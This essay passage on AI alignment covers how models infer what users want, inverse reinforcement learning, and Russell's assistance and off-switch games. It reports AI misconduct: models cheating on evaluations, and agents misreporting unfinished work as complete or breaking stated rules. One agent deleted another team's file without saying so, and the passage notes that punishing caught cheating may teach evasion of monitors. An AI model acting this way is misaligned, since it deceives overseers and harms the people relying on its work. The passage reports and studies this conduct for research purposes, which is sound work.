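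That fall is hard to interpret because the harsh prompt specified exactly what counted as cheating, which corrects ignorance, and also threatened the models with failure, which changes their incentives. The remaining cheating is easier to interpret, since a model that breaks a rule it has just read can't have lacked the information.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found both kinds of failure in one set of tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions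 as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. AISI says this may have been "genuine misunderstanding". In other runs, though, a model considered in its written reasoning whether the next step would be cheating, and then took it.

### Reading a goal from inside a model

Asking a model what the user wanted works only if its answers are accurate. Researchers can instead look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a message. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the network must contain information about that fact.

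Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used probes to study a familiar annoyance, in which a chatbot suggests improvements to something a user has made when the user hoped for praise. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, which in this case presented the birdhouse and said that it now worked. Just before this, the sender said in one message that they were proud of it and in the other that they wanted blunt criticism.

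Each wish had eight wordings. Kwon trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning particular words. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe identified the sender's wish every time at the best layer, while a classifier that only counted words was right 48 per cent of the time, about chance. When the sender never stated the wish and only mentioned, say, that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, probes scored between 87 and 95 per cent across six models. Word counting reached 65 per cent in these cases, so part of the answer could be inferred from the words alone.

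The model acted on senders' wishes much less reliably than the probe identified them. When senders wanted their work acknowledged, Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish 65 per cent of the time and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon then tried steering the model by adding a pattern of numbers to its activations while it wrote. The pattern came from a classifier that separated the two wishes, and it raised the figure to 98 per cent. A plain instruction in the prompt raised it to 93 per cent. Telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent, apparently because the model treated this as an instruction to help.

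The problem was substantial in only three of the six models, which respected the wish for acknowledgement between 57 and 65 per cent of the time. The others respected it between 82 and 93 per cent of the time. The probe detected the stated wish perfectly in all six, so the models must have differed in how they used that information. Kwon suggests that some models have a stronger tendency to offer feedback. Size does not fully explain the difference, because Mistral-7B respected the wish more often than a Qwen model with twice as many parameters. A test that Kwon preregistered to explain the pattern was inconclusive.

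The study, by one independent researcher working with small models, shows less than its title suggests. A probe can find information that a network never uses. Steering is meant to show that the network does use it, but the steering pattern pushed the models towards congratulation in general rather than towards what each sender wanted. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies containing criticism fell from 77 to 7 per cent on one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent on another. When Kwon steered on a different contrast, between people who want a difficulty heard and people who want it solved, random patterns changed the replies about as much as the learned one.

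Even so, the birdhouse replies are a useful addition to the o3 case, because they involve no rival goal. o3 pursued a high score instead of what the user wanted, whereas a model that offers tips to a proud carpenter does so out of a habit that overrides what it knows about the person. On Leike's rule this is still an alignment problem, since the model could have written the right reply. "Motive" therefore has to cover habits as well as aims, and improving the user model does not change either one.

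### Failures in ordinary work

The experiments described so far used artificial tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved when he used them for large projects that were hard to check. The models often stopped early, said they had finished, and played down what they had left out. When he had Opus 4.5 reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without telling him. But if he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

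This resembles o3's ten answers, and Greenblatt takes it as a sign that the model may have known "at some level" that the work was unfinished. He isn't sure whether that knowledge was available to the model while it worked, or whether the models believed the excuses they gave for stopping. He guesses that training rewarded work that looked complete, on tasks where graders couldn't easily tell whether it was. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent plan to deceive him.

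Greenblatt also says it is unclear in many of his examples how much of the problem was alignment and how much was a lack of capability. His tasks were unusually difficult, and he expects people who do routine programming and supervise the model closely to see much less of this behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives some measured support for his impression, citing a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at some tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year.

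*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more typical use. It draws on 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands for the developer. A language model searched the logs for places where a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass discarded claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. The paper calls all of them misalignment, but it uses the word for any visible breakdown between developer and agent, so the episodes include honest mistakes.

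In 38 per cent of the episodes, the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated. In 27 per cent it misread what the developer wanted, for instance by building an endlessly scrolling page when the developer had asked for pagination and meant numbered pages. In 23 per cent it misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too soon. An episode could fall into several categories. The following table lists the causes that Tang and colleagues assigned. The right-hand column is not from the paper.

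| Cause | Share of episodes | Would a better model of the developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% | No, the developer had already said it |
| The log does not show the cause | 26.9% | Unknown |
| The instruction was vague or inconsistent | 15.4% | Yes |
| The agent acted before looking at enough of the project | 11.1% | Rarely, since it lacked facts about the code |
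| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | Sometimes |
| The agent lost track of earlier decisions | 4.3% | Yes, if the model keeps a record of them |
| The agent's default habits overrode a stated rule | 2.4% | No |

The paper uses the top row as a residual category for instructions that an agent received and didn't follow, when no more specific cause fits. The row therefore shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which agents knew what developers wanted and didn't care. An agent may have been careless, or may have lost the instruction among thousands of lines of code. The labels are also rough, since two researchers who independently assigned causes to the same 100 episodes agreed on 65 per cent. Still, the developers in that row had already stated their preference, so a system for inferring unstated preferences would not have helped.

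Over the study period, from February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per message became rarer. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of them, while broken rules and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than obedience or honest reporting, because tests can check whether code works. If they are right, agents will keep improving at the job faster than they improve at doing it as the developer asked.

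About 90 per cent of these failures did no harm beyond wasting developers' effort and reducing their trust. But when the log showed a problem being fixed, the developer had nearly always had to complain first.

By the end of 2026, the best models rarely cheated in at least one set of tests. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

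Differences in understanding probably don't explain such a wide range. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can change what a model does with its knowledge of the user's wishes. Low rates still warrant caution because, according to METR, punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

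Gray Swan's figures also don't distinguish agents that ignore other people's interests from agents that don't notice them. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This counts as cheating whether or not the agent noticed that the other team needed the file.

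### Needs that models fail to notice

There is good evidence that many failures really are failures to infer. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test from transcripts of real speech at work, in lessons and in daily life. At each point in a conversation, a model had to offer useful help or stay silent. At about 42 per cent of these points, people had an unstated need, such as an overlooked risk or a missing fact, much like the forgotten two o'clock meeting.

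Some models did very badly at the points where help was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded correctly 18.8 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 32.3 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 38.9 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 83.3 per cent. These were mostly small, fast models, and stronger ones may well do better. Several models did worse in long conversations. GPT-5-Mini caught 80 per cent of the needs in the first four turns, but only 51 per cent in turns 57 to 60.

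The scores don't measure inference alone, because silence at a moment of need counts as an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 93 per cent of the time when no help was needed, so it may have recognised some needs but chosen not to interrupt, as Horvitz's calendar helper did when the user was unlikely to want help. Xie and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing each model with prompts that encouraged or discouraged speaking up, and reporting its best result.

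Their training experiment is better evidence. Training an open model on about 100,000 examples raised the share of needs it caught from 28.8 to 83.1 per cent. Its accuracy when nobody needed anything fell only from 88.9 to 85.2 per cent, whereas a model that had only become more willing to speak would have interrupted far more often. The model had become much better at distinguishing people who needed help from people who didn't, which is the kind of improvement that work on user models aims for.

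The Codex test does not settle whether the untrained model was misaligned or incapable. Under the test, a model is capable of whatever a little extra training can bring out, and a hundred thousand examples is tiny next to the data used in a language model's initial training. One could therefore say that the model could already notice people's needs and was misaligned because it did not mention them. One could also say that the training taught it something new, so it had previously lacked the ability. The test depends on telling these cases apart, and Chen and colleagues give no procedure for doing so.

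### Telling the two apart in a single case

In one task, METR told models to use only a small set of permitted operations. The models often used forbidden ones, which the scoring program sometimes missed, and got very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break rules to score well or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count.

A transcript alone often can't show whether a model forgot a rule or broke it to get a higher score, but further runs can. METR could have repeated the rule just before the model wrote its final program. A model that had forgotten the rule would then mostly obey it. METR could also have changed the scoring so that the forbidden operations earned nothing extra. A model that had used them to raise its score would then have no reason to, while one that had forgotten the rule would use them about as often as before.

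Researchers could tell the assistant that booked the wrong flight to Lisbon about the meeting, and could also move the commission to a different flight. If the assistant switches flights whenever the commission moves, it is not choosing them for the traveller. It is best to make one change at a time and keep the wording neutral. "She has a meeting at two" states a fact, but a warning about the consequences of a bad booking also gives the assistant a reason to behave, which is why Kouremetis's harsh prompt is hard to interpret. Each version also needs many runs, because the same model can cheat on one attempt and not on the next. o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs with the scientists, so a single run could have made it look honest.

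Some cases will involve both missing information and acting against the user's intention. An assistant might book a better flight once it is told about the user's meeting, but still choose whichever of the remaining flights pays it the highest commission. And if it missed the meeting because it stopped looking once it found a flight that paid a commission, telling it about the meeting would correct only that booking.

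Developers who use coding agents can try a rough version of this themselves. Before accepting a piece of work, they can ask the agent which instructions it hasn't carried out, then tell it to carry them out. If it lists them correctly and completes them, it had understood the request and had the skill to fulfil it.

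## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Researchers can test whether an assistant was ignorant or unwilling only because they already know what the user wants. The assistant has to find out, and much of its evidence is the user's behaviour. AI systems have become very good at predicting what people do. If predicting someone well amounted to knowing what they want, general progress in AI would improve preference modelling without any separate work on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a good test of this idea because its mathematics shows what behaviour can and can't reveal.

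### From actions back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using IRL to teach machines a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

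Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describes behaviour in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. A *state* is a situation a person can be in, and an *action* is something they can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *reward* is a number for how good it is to be in a state. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later is worth nine tenths of the same reward now.

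Suppose a woman spends every lunch break in either a café or a park, and wherever she was yesterday, she goes to the café today. Ng and Russell's condition picks out every reward function for which this policy is the best possible. Let *R* be the list of rewards, *P* the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her usual policy, and *A* the same table for some other action. The derivation, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out in full, goes like this:

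1. The value *V* of being in a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so *V* = *R* + γ*PV*.
2. Solving for *V* gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
3. If her policy is the best possible, she can't gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. So *PV* must be at least as large as *AV* in every state.
4. Putting these together, (*P* − *A*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every alternative action.

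For the lunch breaks, the condition requires only that the café's reward be at least as high as the park's. Rewards of 5 for the café and 4 for the park meet it, as do 100 and −100, or 0 and 0. If nothing brings her any reward, the policy she follows is as good as any other. Setting *R* to zero makes *V* zero, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits the observed behaviour in every IRL problem, however long the observer watches.

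Researchers therefore add rules for choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and that are zero in most states. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) proposes choosing a reward under which the expert does much better than someone acting at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards to add up to one, which fixes their scale and rules out a reward of zero everywhere, although an equal reward everywhere still fits.

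With such rules, IRL can work well. Zhu and colleagues gave their program the best possible policy for a grid of 256 squares with hidden rewards. The rewards it recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where random rewards would score about 0, and acting on them gave the right move in 94 per cent of squares. But the observed behaviour was perfect and the program knew exactly how the grid worked. When someone switches between conflicting goals, as people often do, Zhu and colleagues warn that the basic method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They propose dividing the record into periods and inferring a separate reward for each, which requires knowing when the person changed goals.

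Observing someone in more environments also helps. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can choose the environments, and watch the person behave optimally in each, needs only a few to recover the person's rewards, except for the units and the zero point. Nothing of interest is lost, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The method fails only if the person is indifferent to everything.

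This result is the closest that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes to showing that enough data will reveal what people want, but the proof assumes that the person always makes the best possible choice.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose what is best for them, even by their own standards. Most IRL algorithms that allow for this use some version of the Boltzmann model, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as "a form of noisy optimality". In its simplest form, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is the option's reward and β measures how reliably they choose well. A person with a very high β nearly always chooses the best option. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is negative, they favour worse options.

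Maximum-entropy IRL applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using location data from more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. A route's reward was the weighted sum of its features, and its probability was proportional to the exponential of that reward. The program adjusted the weights until the routes it predicted had, on average, the same features as the routes the drivers took.

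On 7,403 trips that Ziebart and colleagues held out for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The weights also looked like preferences, since they gave each kind of turn and road a penalty in seconds. But a driver may avoid a left turn out of dislike, out of habit, or from a mistaken belief that it is slow. The model matches the drivers' behaviour in all of these cases, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that the match holds "regardless of the actual reward weights" that the drivers had.

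They also give an example in which the choice of noise model changes the answer. Three routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. If a driver who likes all three equally chooses at random at each junction, the separate route gets half the trips and the others get a quarter each. If the driver chooses at random among whole routes, each gets a third. Suppose an observer sees a driver take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Both models can fit these trips perfectly, but an observer using the junction model concludes that the driver has no preference, while one using the whole-route model concludes that the driver prefers the separate route.

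### Cake and fruit

Suppose a man chooses between cake and fruit at his canteen every day, and picks cake 80 per cent of the time. His odds of picking cake are four to one. In the Boltzmann model these odds equal exp(β × *D*), where *D* is the reward of cake minus the reward of fruit, so β × *D* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. His choices determine only this product, not the separate values of β and *D*.

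| β | Reward difference *D* | What the man is like | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Likes cake somewhat more and chooses fairly reliably | 80% |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Likes cake far more but chooses carelessly | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 | Would be better off with fruit but tends to choose badly | 80% |

A canteen manager deciding how much cake to order needs only the last column. An assistant that orders the man's lunch also needs to know which row describes him, because if it is the bottom row, the assistant should order fruit. It can't learn this by getting better at predicting his choices, since the prediction is the same in every row.

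Data about other choices would help a little. If he also picks cake over biscuits 60 per cent of the time, β times the difference in reward between them is about 0.41. If β is the same in both choices, the gap between cake and fruit is about 3.4 times the gap between cake and biscuits. So his behaviour can show how the gaps between his options compare, but not which end of the ranking is the top. If β is −1, he likes fruit best and cake least, and the model still fits all his choices.

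The difference between the top two rows matters less, because for one person it is only a change of units. It becomes important when an assistant has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose the man has to share a single dessert with a colleague who picks fruit over cake 80 per cent of the time. If they choose equally reliably, their preferences are equally strong and the assistant might as well toss a coin. If the man's β is 0.1 and his colleague's is 1, he cares ten times as much and the assistant should choose cake.

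### Perfect prediction and the simplest explanation

The problem would remain even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.

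Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Consider some very short explanations of the man in the canteen:

- He wants nothing, and would do what he does whatever the rewards were.
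- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake.
- At every moment he wants to avoid doing what he does, and he always fails.

A programmer could write any of these explanations by adding a line or two to a description of his behaviour, so hardly any explanation that fits could be much shorter. A sensible explanation is that he enjoys cake, would like to be healthier and has little willpower at noon, but it needs many more details. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses his rewards and adds that he always pursues the reverse of what he wants.

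The result has its own assumptions. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are long, and they support this with evidence that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of the effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

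The reversed explanation is not a serious practical worry. Hardly anyone believes that people pursue the opposite of what they want in everything they do, and a designer can rule it out by requiring β to be positive. But that requirement comes from the designer rather than the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. Cases where a person generally chooses well but may be choosing badly in one part of life are harder. For example, a positive β doesn't settle whether a smoker who buys a packet every morning is getting what he wants.

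In their poker example, Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. She stays in. She may want the money and trust the probabilities, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two possible rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same move. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would interpret that using our existing assumptions about people. Looking inside her head might also help, if we could tell which part of what we found represented the cards and which represented Bob.

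### Better than the person it learned from

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considers it far from solved.

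Christiano argues that more accurate models of an expert are better if a machine only needs to do a task as well as the expert. But a perfectly accurate model reproduces the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the machine must distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should correct. The model of human error provides that information, so Christiano calls it "the main affair".

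Some tasks provide an independent check. A system that learns from a doctor's prescriptions can use data on which patients recovered to identify some of the doctor's mistakes, without a theory of medical judgement. There is no equivalent check for the man in the canteen. His weight and blood sugar are facts about his health, but the system still has to infer whether they matter more to him than cake.

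Christiano expects ordinary AI progress to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he says he cares most about "the residual", which is what controlling AI requires beyond what building it requires. On this view, the prediction part of preference modelling is a capability that ordinary progress will produce, while the error model is safety work that it may not produce. He isn't sure that the residual problem has an answer. He thinks progress in cognitive science might solve it but is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

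### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Any system that infers preferences has to assume something about how people choose, and that assumption will be somewhat wrong. This would be tolerable if small errors in the assumption led to only small errors in the inferred preferences. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied whether they do.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) first asked which errors are harmless. No error is harmless for an observer who assumes that people choose perfectly. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will correctly infer which actions are best as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation, even if their mistakes follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes. To rank every course of action correctly, including the inferior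 ones, the observer can be wrong only about β, and β must be positive. These guarantees therefore don't cover the man who tends to choose badly, or anyone else who takes a worse option more often than the best one, such as a traveller who plans only one step ahead and keeps choosing the wrong road.

Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models could tolerate an error about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to. This surprised them, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. But their test required an exact match with the person's true ranking, and they presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would give a roughly right answer.

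In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They found that however small the error in the discount factor, there is no guarantee that this distance will be below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

A tiny error in the observer's assumptions can grow. Suppose the observer assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.9 when the person's real one is 0.91. The inferred reward function might include a loss of 1,000 points on entering some state and a gain of 1,111 points on leaving it a year later. At 0.9, the later gain is worth 1,000 points today, so the two cancel and have no effect on predicted behaviour. At 0.91, the pair is worth about 11 points, enough to outweigh a real preference worth one or two.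 Because the pair never affected the predictions, the data did not limit its size, and it could as easily have been a thousand times larger.

They proved something similar about small errors in the observed behaviour. If the man in the canteen picks cake 51 per cent of the time, he slightly prefers it, and if he picks it 49 per cent of the time, he slightly prefers fruit. These are opposite preferences, but an observer could easily confuse them. The result may sound worse than it is, because the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, and someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing by getting the wrong dessert. The confusion is serious only if he has a strong preference but chooses so carelessly that his choices barely show it.

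These worst-case results show that some reward functions will badly mislead the observer, but not how often real people have such reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that the guarantees might improve if researchers could rule out some reward functions in advance, or accepted a weaker measure of distance. They still regard the results as "a serious challenge" to using IRL to find out what people want, as opposed to using it to copy skilled behaviour. The case of a system that infers the wrong reward and keeps pursuing it also made Kosoy doubt whether "trying to help" is a clear notion.

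An observer can also be wrong about what options a person had. If a man takes cake because the fruit has run out, an observer who doesn't know this may infer that he prefers cake. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

### Adding, learning and asking

No one disputes the theorem that behaviour alone does not determine preferences. The replies are that nobody has to rely on behaviour alone, or that many tasks don't require complete knowledge of someone's preferences.

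Designers can add assumptions about specific biases. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, built models of people who plan only a short way ahead or who give too much weight to the immediate future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Suppose the man in the canteen orders fruit when he chooses a week in advance but takes cake at the counter. A model that includes temptation can explain both choices as those of a man who prefers fruit but gives in when he sees the cake. This is plausible, and probably how most people would read his behaviour, but it assumes that the choice he makes in advance shows his real preference. Someone could also argue that he is too strict with himself a week ahead and judges better at the counter.

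A system could instead learn from examples how people's choices depart from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It first assumes that a person is roughly Boltzmann-rational, then adjusts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. Another version trains the planner on people whose preferences are already known. Both need a starting point that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained, because someone has to assume that people are roughly rational or decide what the people in the examples really wanted.

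The most obvious solution is to ask the man. This helps a lot in practice, although it leaves the formal problem unchanged, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and Christiano's lookup table already contains his answer to every possible question. If the man says that he wishes he had taken the fruit, an observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say has good evidence that the cake was a mistake. The assumption can fail, as Rich knew when she designed Grundy, but it is modest and most people share it, and it lets the observer learn something that no amount of watching him eat could reveal. People's comparisons of a chatbot's answers, which developers use for RLHF, are also evidence of preferences, and interpreting them requires a similar assumption.

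People's surroundings are also evidence of their preferences. Anca Dragan, who worked on this problem at Berkeley before joining Google DeepMind, used to worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards there. Her student Rohin Shah worked on inferring from the presence of the cards that somebody cares about them. The inference is sound if people generally leave things the way they want them, which is more likely to be true of a house of cards than of a pile of laundry.

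The simple models may be good enough for narrow tasks. Christiano thinks they can work for driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Much of what an assistant does is more like driving than like running a company. Few people who have a meeting at two secretly want to miss it, so the assistant booking the flight to Lisbon can assume the user wants to attend the meetings on their calendar.

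### Language models and judgements about mistakes

Language models have changed the argument more than any of these replies, because they learn from text in which people constantly discuss what others want and whether they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people often agree about each other's preferences and irrational habits, and inferred that they must share normative assumptions that don't come from observation. A model trained to predict what people write must also predict these judgements, so it can learn a good part of our shared assumptions as a by-product, which older IRL systems, with their tables of states and actions, could not.

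Dragan described the change in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). Ten years earlier, she had worried that a robot told to "clean up" would not recognise that it should leave a house of cards standing. By the time of the talk, Google's Gemini gave the right answer when she asked. She now worried that this knowledge "is not the optimization target we give it". Developers were still training models on a separately learned reward, which might differ from the model's own account of what people wanted.

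The natural suggestion is to ask the model and train on its answers. Dragan found this promising but not yet reliable. She gave the example of asking a model whether it would do something that only made people think they were happy if making their lives really better were too costly. The model said no when told to answer yes or no and then explain, giving the reason that the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when told only to answer yes or no. That was in October 2024, and newer models may be more consistent. But human judgements also depend on how a question is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values, and others in which judgements of what is rational differed between cultures. A model that predicted human judgements perfectly would reproduce these differences, so someone would still have to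 decide whose judgement to use and how to ask the question.

More of preference modelling therefore comes automatically with better prediction than the IRL results suggest, but one important part does not. The table divides up the questions about the man in the canteen.

| Question | Can better prediction answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will he take the cake tomorrow? | Yes |
| Will he say afterwards that he regrets it? | Yes, with enough evidence about what he says |
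| Would most people call it a mistake? | Yes, if the system has learned from what people say about such choices |
| Is it a mistake? | Only with an assumption about whose judgement counts, and when |
| Should his assistant order the fruit? | No, this also depends on whether its designers want it to serve his habits, his considered wishes or his health |

The man himself may have no settled answer to the fourth question. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that when a preference is unclear, a machine should protect the person's ability to choose, even if they end up with somewhat less of what they want. In the canteen, the machine would leave both desserts on the menu and let him pick. This too is a normative assumption, but it requires knowing much less about the man than deciding for him would.

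## Uncertainty about preferences as a reason to defer to people

If a machine planning a canteen menu is uncertain which of two desserts a man wants, it leaves both on the menu so that he can choose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the same kind of uncertainty could keep far more powerful machines under human control. His proposal is the strongest argument for counting preference learning as safety work, because a machine built this way accepts correction as part of learning what people want.

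Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, sets out three principles for such machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Engineers usually write down an objective and build a machine that treats it as final. If they leave something out, the machine has no reason to change course when they object. Under Russell's principles, the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, and it starts out uncertain what they are, so an objection is evidence about them. He considers this uncertainty crucial because people can't necessarily put their own preferences into words.

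### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probability that any pair of actions leads from one state to another;
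- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ;
- a prior, meaning the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor for later rewards.

Only the human knows θ, but both the human and the robot know the prior over it. On each turn, they see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot receives the human's actual reward, not its own estimate of that reward.

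In an assistance game, the robot and the human share a payoff, which corrects a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning. With the plain method, a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that they want coffee could end up wanting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective of serving the human never changes, and learning only makes it better at doing so. The game is therefore a mathematical version of the distinction between a system's motivation and its competence.

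The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her. But the robot then infers that she probably has a strong preference for paperclips and makes 90, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so she loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

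The robot decides whether to ask a question in the same way. A question takes a moment of the person's time, and it is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the robot does next by more than that time is worth. The designers don't have to program the robot to ask or tell the person to teach, since both behaviours follow from the shared reward.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value the human knows and the robot doesn't. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

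Suppose the robot is a travel assistant about to buy a non-refundable ticket. It puts the probability that the ticket suits the traveller at 0.8. A suitable ticket is worth +10 to her, and an unsuitable one −20. Buying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she accepts a suitable ticket and refuses an unsuitable one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

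Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is never worse than the other options if the human always decides correctly, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof requires the robot to treat the human's decision as information about what she wants. A robot that treated being switched off as a random event would gain nothing by leaving the off switch connected.

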